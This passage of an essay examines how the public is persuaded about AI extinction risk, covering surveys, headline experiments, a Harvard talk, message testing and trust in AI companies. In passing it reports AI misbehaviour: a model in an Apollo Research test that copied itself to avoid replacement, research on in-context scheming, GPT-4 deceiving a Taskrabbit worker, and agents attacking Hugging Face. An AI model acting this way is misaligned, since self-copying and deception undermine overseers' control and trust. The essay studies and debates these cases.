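The two middle arguments also leave out the steps on which the popular and formal arguments differ. The second species argument doesn't include anything scarce that humans and AI both need. The argument about competent agents leaves out why they would seek power, which is that power is useful for almost any goal. The multi-agent dynamics argument resembles Hendrycks's evolutionary argument but lacks a concrete example, such as companies copying a rival's less scrupulous agents. None of the ten arguments refers to land, energy or materials,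 so the survey didn't test the resource-competition story.

The top-ranked arguments are mostly about people misusing AI or failing to keep up with it. That fits Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans worry about misuse than about autonomous agents.

The argument from expert opinion may have failed because its text gave 5 per cent as an example of the experts' estimates. A commenter noticed that many participants had started with higher estimates than that. Someone who started at 20 per cent and trusted the experts had good reason to lower their estimate.

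### Sliders, buttons and boxes

The answer format also affected people's estimates. Some participants in the AI Impacts survey typed a number, some moved a slider and others pressed a button for a range, such as 5 to 25 per cent. Those using the buttons gave substantially lower estimates, even before they had read an argument. Young suggested that buttons for "less than 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent" made low answers seem more acceptable. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely might type 15 per cent in an empty box, but choose 1 to 5 per cent if it is offered.

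The format also affected how often people seemed to change their minds. Slider users moved much more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Someone who sets the slider at 30, forgets the number and later sets it at 33 has not been persuaded. People changed their answers about as often with buttons as with typed numbers, which surprised Grace, since buttons should have hidden small changes. A person who goes from 8 to 20 per cent, for example, stays in the same range.

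### Headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a larger set of three experiments, which recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. Those who read nothing were the comparison group, whereas the only comparison group in the AI Impacts surveys read the music text.

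Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the rise in the third experiment was 0.31, but this could easily have been chance once Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The headlines did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms such as bias and job losses, which people still considered more likely than an existential catastrophe.

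This is the best evidence here that a message about extinction can change beliefs, though the change is small. It doesn't show that following an argument changes them, because a person could see five alarming headlines and conclude that there must be some truth to them without learning any reason why an AI system would harm anyone.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin put objections to him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event.

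About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 per cent before the event to 70 per cent after it, while the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose by more because people chose from seven ranges and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median could move from one midpoint to the next when a few people near the middle changed their answers. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range.

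The 70 per cent figure comes from people who had chosen to spend an evening on a book whose title predicts that everyone will die, so their views are unlikely to be typical. AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median answer of 5 per cent. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the Harvard respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

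Kestin and Soares compared the same people before and after the talk, so self-selection is less of a problem for the measured change. But people who come to hear an argument may be unusually open to it, and those who disliked the talk may have skipped the second survey. Some may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares for an hour. The study had no comparison group, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the paper.

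The estimates of newcomers changed most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

An argument plausibly has more effect on people who haven't heard it before, but the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone who had just heard several surprising things might rate their earlier knowledge lower. The fall among experts came from two people.

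The Harvard audience heard objections and still became more worried, while the counterarguments in the AI Impacts survey seem to have made people less worried. One likely reason is that Soares could answer the objections. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested following each counterargument with a reply, but nobody has tried this in these surveys yet. The audiences were also very different, so the difference in results may have nothing to do with replies.

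Asking people whether they have changed their minds produces much higher figures. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks, and 79 per cent said they were more concerned afterwards. Only a third of the Harvard respondents raised their estimate after an hour. Wilson's material may have been very good, but it is also easier to tell someone who has just tried to worry you that you are "more concerned" than to give them a higher estimate.

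### Messages meant to make people act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Their paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, came from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations and argues for mobilising the public to demand AI regulation. In October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and picked the most and least compelling.

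Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and, last, existential risk. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, was largely responsible for mental health's low score. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary calls it the weakest across all demographics.

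This method compares messages but doesn't measure how much effect each one has. A message can come last because it has little effect or because the others are even more effective. Choosing a message in a survey also takes much less commitment than signing a petition. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as a political issue, because they thought they were responsible for retraining.

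Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. They acknowledge having no direct evidence of these effects in the case of AI. The first explanation fits poorly with Hoes and Gilardi's results, since headlines about extinction made people slightly more inclined to believe in the danger, though people may accept a frightening claim and still prefer not to think about it.

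The most effective messages were about jobs. A job that goes to an AI is not available to a person, so these messages did concern a kind of competition, though for work rather than for energy or land.

Engagious, a research firm, recommends starting with worries like these and working up to catastrophe. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups, in July and August, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious does not name its client or give the number of participants.

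The recommended script starts with present problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then covers the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, future catastrophes, and finally regulation. Data centres are the only item that resembles the resource-competition story, and the script presents them as a current problem rather than a reason to expect disaster.

In the first round, Engagious used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe seem plausible. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced them with the Hugging Face story. Most participants had not heard it, and many were horrified. Engagious credits the story with a "sizable persuasive effect". That is plausible, but Engagious also made other changes to the script. It called AI "dehumanizing" instead of claiming that it makes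 people dumber, and it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Engagious had also expected from the start that present problems should come first, and it reports no test of the reverse order in the memo.

Participants supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So a campaign might win support for a law without persuading anyone of the argument behind it. Conversely, Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that nearly all the voters who called extinction likely in The Argument's poll left AI out of their top two issues.

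Optimistic messages have had mixed results. Engagious also tested a script about AI's benefits, and participants did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. But *The Two Distinct Realities of AI Adoption* (Holtz and Hobson, 2026) reports that 37 per cent of people became more positive after hearing about AI's benefits, in research by the communications firm FGS Global with more than 7,000 people in seven countries. The FGS participants may have heard more modest promises, or a script whose author wanted it to succeed.

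### Did anyone understand the argument?

None of these studies tested whether people understood the reasoning they had heard. The AI Impacts survey came closest by asking, "Do you understand this argument?" But people who have misread an argument will often think they understand it and say yes. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5, cut their estimate from 26 per cent to 0, and explained that most people expect AI to turn out well.

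In the Harvard survey, people's average confidence in their estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 out of 5, and those whose estimates rose tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity, but it could equally mean that a good speaker makes people feel sure of themselves.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) scored Americans' knowledge of what AI systems can do. Just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer correctly judged its ability to resist being shut down. A person could get both right and still think that a machine resists shutdown because it is afraid to die.

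The Hugging Face story could have made people believe in the danger while giving them the wrong idea of where it comes from. Participants in the second round of dial tests brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps because the script had mentioned Hollywood. They may have pictured machines turning against people, but the investigation by Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how a test scored them. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* disputes even that a rogue AI escaped, and blames a chain of poor human decisions.

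Researchers could easily add a test of understanding by asking people who have read an argument whether nearly free energy would make the danger much smaller. Those who understood the resource-competition story should say yes, while those who understood instrumental convergence should say that much of the danger would remain.

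## Whether mismatched reasons damage trust

Suppose an AI researcher warns on the radio that advanced AI could disempower humanity. The researcher's argument is based on instrumental convergence, but Maria, a listener, takes the warning to mean that machines will want to rule people, and she believes it. A mismatch like this occurs when a listener accepts a warning for a different reason than the speaker's.

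A month later, Maria reads Pinker's argument that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. It is a good answer to her reason for worrying, so she stops, although it doesn't address the researcher's argument. She might also trust the researcher less, if she blames the researcher for the idea that machines want to rule, since she got it while listening to that argument.

Speakers can also damage trust by overstating what a formal result proves. Someone who says mathematicians have proved that AI will seek power leaves out the theorem's conditions. Listeners who later read about shuffled rewards, or about Turner's own doubts, may conclude that the speaker was bluffing.

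Describing an experiment without mentioning the instructions the AI was given is probably worse for trust. People find a machine's behaviour much less surprising once they learn that someone asked for it, and they may think the omission was deliberate even when it wasn't.

### A chatbot's "desire to survive"

In July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, lectured at the Royal Institution in London. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes one of his examples, in which researchers told a chatbot that they would replace it with a different version on another server, then discovered that it had copied itself there. Hinton concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do".

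Quanta Magazine traces the story to a test by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. The testers gave the model the goal of advancing renewable energy around the world "at all cost" and told it that "nothing else matters". The model then received a company email announcing that the company had dropped this goal and was shutting the model down. The email also explained how the model might copy itself to the new server.

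Once we take the model's instructions into account, the test gives little support to the idea that chatbots want to live as people do. But it fits instrumental convergence fairly well, because copying itself would have helped the model achieve its assigned goal. The test can't show whether a model would go that far if nobody had told it to ignore everything else. Critics such as Thorstad care about this question because an agent's other values would normally hold it back.

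Apollo's own paper, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), reports rare cases in which models schemed when they had a goal but no strong push to pursue it. People who hear only Hinton's version will therefore overestimate the evidence, while those who hear only about the instructions may underestimate it.

Hinton's own reason seems to have been instrumental convergence. When the magazine's writer asked whether Anthropic's Claude has a survival instinct, Hinton answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. He was describing survival as a means to other goals, but the audience in London heard about a desire.

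The writer then consulted two sceptics. Melanie Mitchell objected that a person asked to fetch coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the world's resources. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, argued that a system would care about surviving only if it had something like a living body, which falls apart unless it keeps maintaining itself. The writer came away convinced that people had no reason to fear AIs developing a will to live and destroying them to avoid shutdown, unless people told the AIs to.

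Mitchell's objection addresses the convergence argument. Di Paolo's may not, and it doesn't refute that argument, because Omohundro's chess robot avoids being unplugged without valuing its existence for its own sake. The article treats both objections as answers to the same horror story. This is one writer's reaction and doesn't show how often this happens, but it is close to what happened to Maria.

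Quanta Magazine's debunking may itself be slightly wrong. Hinton said the remarks came from a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (the company's published account of how it tested the model), so Quanta may have attached the instructions from one test to a story about another.

The article also criticises the historian Yuval Noah Harari for saying that GPT-4 thought of hiring a worker on the website Taskrabbit and lied to the worker about being a robot. Researchers had told the model to hire someone and had supplied the account and a false name. But OpenAI's system card had also left out the prompts, so Harari was repeating the published version. Four days after the article appeared, the magazine corrected its own description of how the researchers had intervened.

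### Right conclusions for wrong reasons

There is a reasonable case for not worrying that the popular and formal reasons differ. Most people believe most scientific conclusions on rough grounds, and they often act sensibly anyway. When London built its sewers in the mid-nineteenth century, many supporters thought cholera came from foul air. The sewers carried waste away from the drinking water, and cholera disappeared from the city. Insisting that everyone first accept the correct theory, that water carried the disease, might only have delayed the work.

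However, the same mistaken theory had earlier led officials to flush the city's cesspools into the Thames to get rid of the smell, while many Londoners were drinking from the river. Whether a wrong reason does harm depends on what it leads people to do. Someone who fears a fight with AI over electricity might be satisfied with more power stations, and someone who fears hostile machines might trust a friendly one. Neither response would deal with a system that resists shutdown to finish its task.

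Research on risk communication has examined this problem with other dangers. *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* (2002), by Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman, starts from the idea that people decide what to do about a danger based on their picture of how it works. Communicators first map what experts know about the causes, interview people who answer in their own words, and survey a larger group to learn how common each belief is. They then write a message that addresses the important gaps between what people believe and what experts know, and test it on readers.

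One of their examples is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Radon decays within days, and better ventilation can solve the problem. But some people assumed that radioactivity lasts for ages and that a contaminated house would be ruined for good, so they saw little point in testing. Telling them more forcefully that radon was dangerous wouldn't have helped.

An even closer parallel comes from interviews about climate change that Ann Bostrom and colleagues published in 1994. Many interviewees confused global warming with the hole in the ozone layer and blamed spray cans. They were right that the planet was warming, but their reason led them towards the wrong remedy.

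This approach requires the public to learn only the expert knowledge that would change a decision. By that standard, people can have a view about AI policy without knowing what a Markov decision process is, but they probably need to know that a system with a harmless goal may still be unsafe. The resource-competition story can leave them believing that a harmless goal makes a system safe.

### Answering objections and correcting mistakes

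More accurate detail might help, or it might just give people reasons to doubt. In 1999, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe pooled the results of experiments that compared one-sided messages with messages that also mentioned objections. Messages that answered the objections were slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones (a correlation of about 0.08), while messages that mentioned objections without answering them were slightly less persuasive (about −0.05).

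These effects are small. If half of all listeners were persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that the speaker persuaded about 54 out of 100 of those who heard the objections answered and 46 out of 100 of those who heard only one side. Answering objections also tended to make the speaker more credible, which matters more here. These results fit the AI Impacts survey, in which unanswered counterarguments seem to have lowered people's estimates of the danger.

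Corrections have larger effects. Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy combined 65 studies in 2018 and found a correlation of 0.35 between receiving a correction and moving away from the false belief. Corrections that offered a coherent alternative account had the largest effect, at 0.55, compared with 0.25 for fact-checks and 0.14 for appeals to the credibility of a source. In 2020, Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found that false information still had a small effect on people's thinking after it was corrected, with a correlation of 0.05.

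A 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert suggests why an alternative account helps. People read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that there were paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and later that the closet had been empty. Many still blamed the paint and gas when explaining details of the fire. Readers blamed them much less when the reports gave another cause, arson.

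So a researcher who corrects the rivalry version of the popular story should probably also offer a replacement, for example that a system with no ill will could still resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. Only denying that machines will hate us leaves listeners to either keep the old story or drop the warning. This is an extrapolation, since these experiments were about other subjects and mostly measured belief, not trust in whoever told the first version.

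### Whom people trust on AI

Trust in the leaders of AI companies is already low. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 24 per cent of American adults had a lot of trust or some trust in them, 29 per cent had not so much, and 45 per cent had none at all. Johnson (2026) likewise writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters don't trust these leaders to act in society's best interests.

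Many people think AI companies have some good motives. In a May 2026 poll, CBS News (2026) asked what the companies were trying to achieve by encouraging the use of AI. Seventy-eight per cent of adults thought they were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace workers. But 71 per cent thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49 per cent must have thought the companies wanted both power and progress.

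People trust scientists much more. Pew found in late 2024 that 76 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. On AI safety, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, lists university researchers, international bodies and non-profit researchers among the sources people trust for guidance, though one in five respondents trusted nobody.

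Distrust doesn't seem to stop people from worrying. Of the people in Bryson Gillette's survey who knew most about current AI, 26 per cent trusted no one for guidance, yet 79 per cent considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those who knew least. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of adults have little or no trust in AI leaders and 73 per cent are concerned about human survival, so at least 47 per cent are in both groups. Distrust may be part of the reason many of them are concerned, since a dangerous technology is more worrying in the hands of people one doesn't trust.

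None of this shows that mismatched reasons have damaged trust. People might distrust AI companies because of job losses, privacy or their founders' wealth, and would do so even if every warning had been perfectly reasoned.

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 Americans with those of the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential people in AI. The public feared that AI would get out of control, while the influential figures emphasised regulation. The two groups had not answered the same questions, because the influential figures' views came from magazine interviews tailored to each person. The paper suggests that the talk of regulation seemed to deflect attention from making money, which shows that academics can share the public's suspicion.

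### The warnings of September 2026

That suspicion was very visible in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger also put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

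*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) includes two qualifications that its headline omits. Hubinger thought current risks were low, and the 10% estimate was for a future without proper safeguards. A reader who saw only the headline could easily have taken the estimate as a forecast of what will happen regardless of what anyone does.

The number itself annoyed some people in the industry. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title assume it is an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a track record of predicting one. This is also a mismatch, because the listener relies on the speaker's authority for a number that summarises a judgement about arguments. Even if the judgement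 is good, a listener who expected something like an epidemiologist's forecast could feel cheated on learning how it was made.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted that he could testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking. But Marcus considered other parts of the warning speculative or outside Coxon's expertise, and he rejected the prediction of extinction by 2030. This seems the right way to treat such testimony, which is good evidence that people inside the companies are frightened but much weaker evidence that their fear is justified.

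Other critics questioned the motives behind extinction warnings. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that the warnings can double as advertising for the technology's power. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) added that they distract from the damage AI is already doing, and Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, said the AI industry itself had imposed the extinction story.

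Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered these charges by pointing to who holds the view. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10 per cent or more. Company leaders also gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Other researchers supported Coxon and Hubinger as well. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

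Alexander's evidence counts strongly against the claim that companies invented the danger to raise their share prices. It counts less against Serazio's claim, because a sincere warning can still help sell a product. It doesn't show whether the warning is true, which depends on the arguments, not on who gains from them.

A mismatch could damage trust more among listeners who already suspect that a company's warnings are advertising. A listener who trusts the company and learns that a story about a scheming chatbot left out the prompt may put the omission down to carelessness. A suspicious listener can explain it as advertising, which is how Quanta Magazine explains the missing prompts in OpenAI's system card.

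### How strong an argument policy needs

Mismatched reasons matter for governments too, because a law can win support from people who have no good argument for it. Thorstad writes that the unprecedented international concern about existential risk from AI should have "a correspondingly strong argument" behind it. Examples of this concern include the 2023 summit convened by the British prime minister Rishi Sunak, more than $600 million given to the Future of Life Institute, and SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. Thorstad considers the argument from power-seeking one of the two main arguments for the danger, and thinks its leading defences fail. The other is that AI will rapidly improve itself, which Thorstad has also challenged.

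The principle seems right, but how strong an argument has to be depends on how much the measure would give up and what else supports it. In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 per cent of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. A government could defend such standards by pointing to misuse or to the break-ins during security tests, without relying on a theorem. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. A halt needs a stronger case because it would mean giving up much more.

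Public fear can't make up for a weak case. Suppose voters support a halt because they expect a war with a rival species, while officials defend it by citing the shutdown theorems. Pinker's argument could then convince the voters that their reason is wrong, and Thorstad's could do the same for the officials, even if there were a better reason for a halt that nobody had given them.

### Testing for lost trust

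None of the studies cited here directly tests whether mismatched reasons damage trust. The experiments on corrections come closest, but they don't separate a speaker's real reason from the one the listener understood.

A direct test could have participants read a named researcher's warning about AI. A randomly chosen half would see the warning justified by the resource-competition story, and the other half would see it justified by instrumental convergence. A week later, half of each group would read a rebuttal of the resource-competition story, and the rest would read an unrelated article. Everyone would then rate the danger, their trust in the researcher and their support for a particular law.

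The rebuttal should lower trust much more among people who read the resource-competition story than among those who read about convergence if mismatches are costly, and by about the same amount in both groups if simple stories are harmless. The study would need about 3,100 people to finish it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small difference, a fifth of a standard deviation. For a fair comparison, the two versions of the warning would have to be about equally persuasive at the start.

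An extra group could read the resource-competition story and then, before the rebuttal, a note from the same researcher explaining that the story was a simplification and that the real argument rests on convergence. If trust fell less in that group, researchers could keep using simple stories as long as they said they were simplifying. The experimenters should also ask all participants at the end what they think the researcher's argument was, since some who read about convergence will misremember it as a war over electricity.
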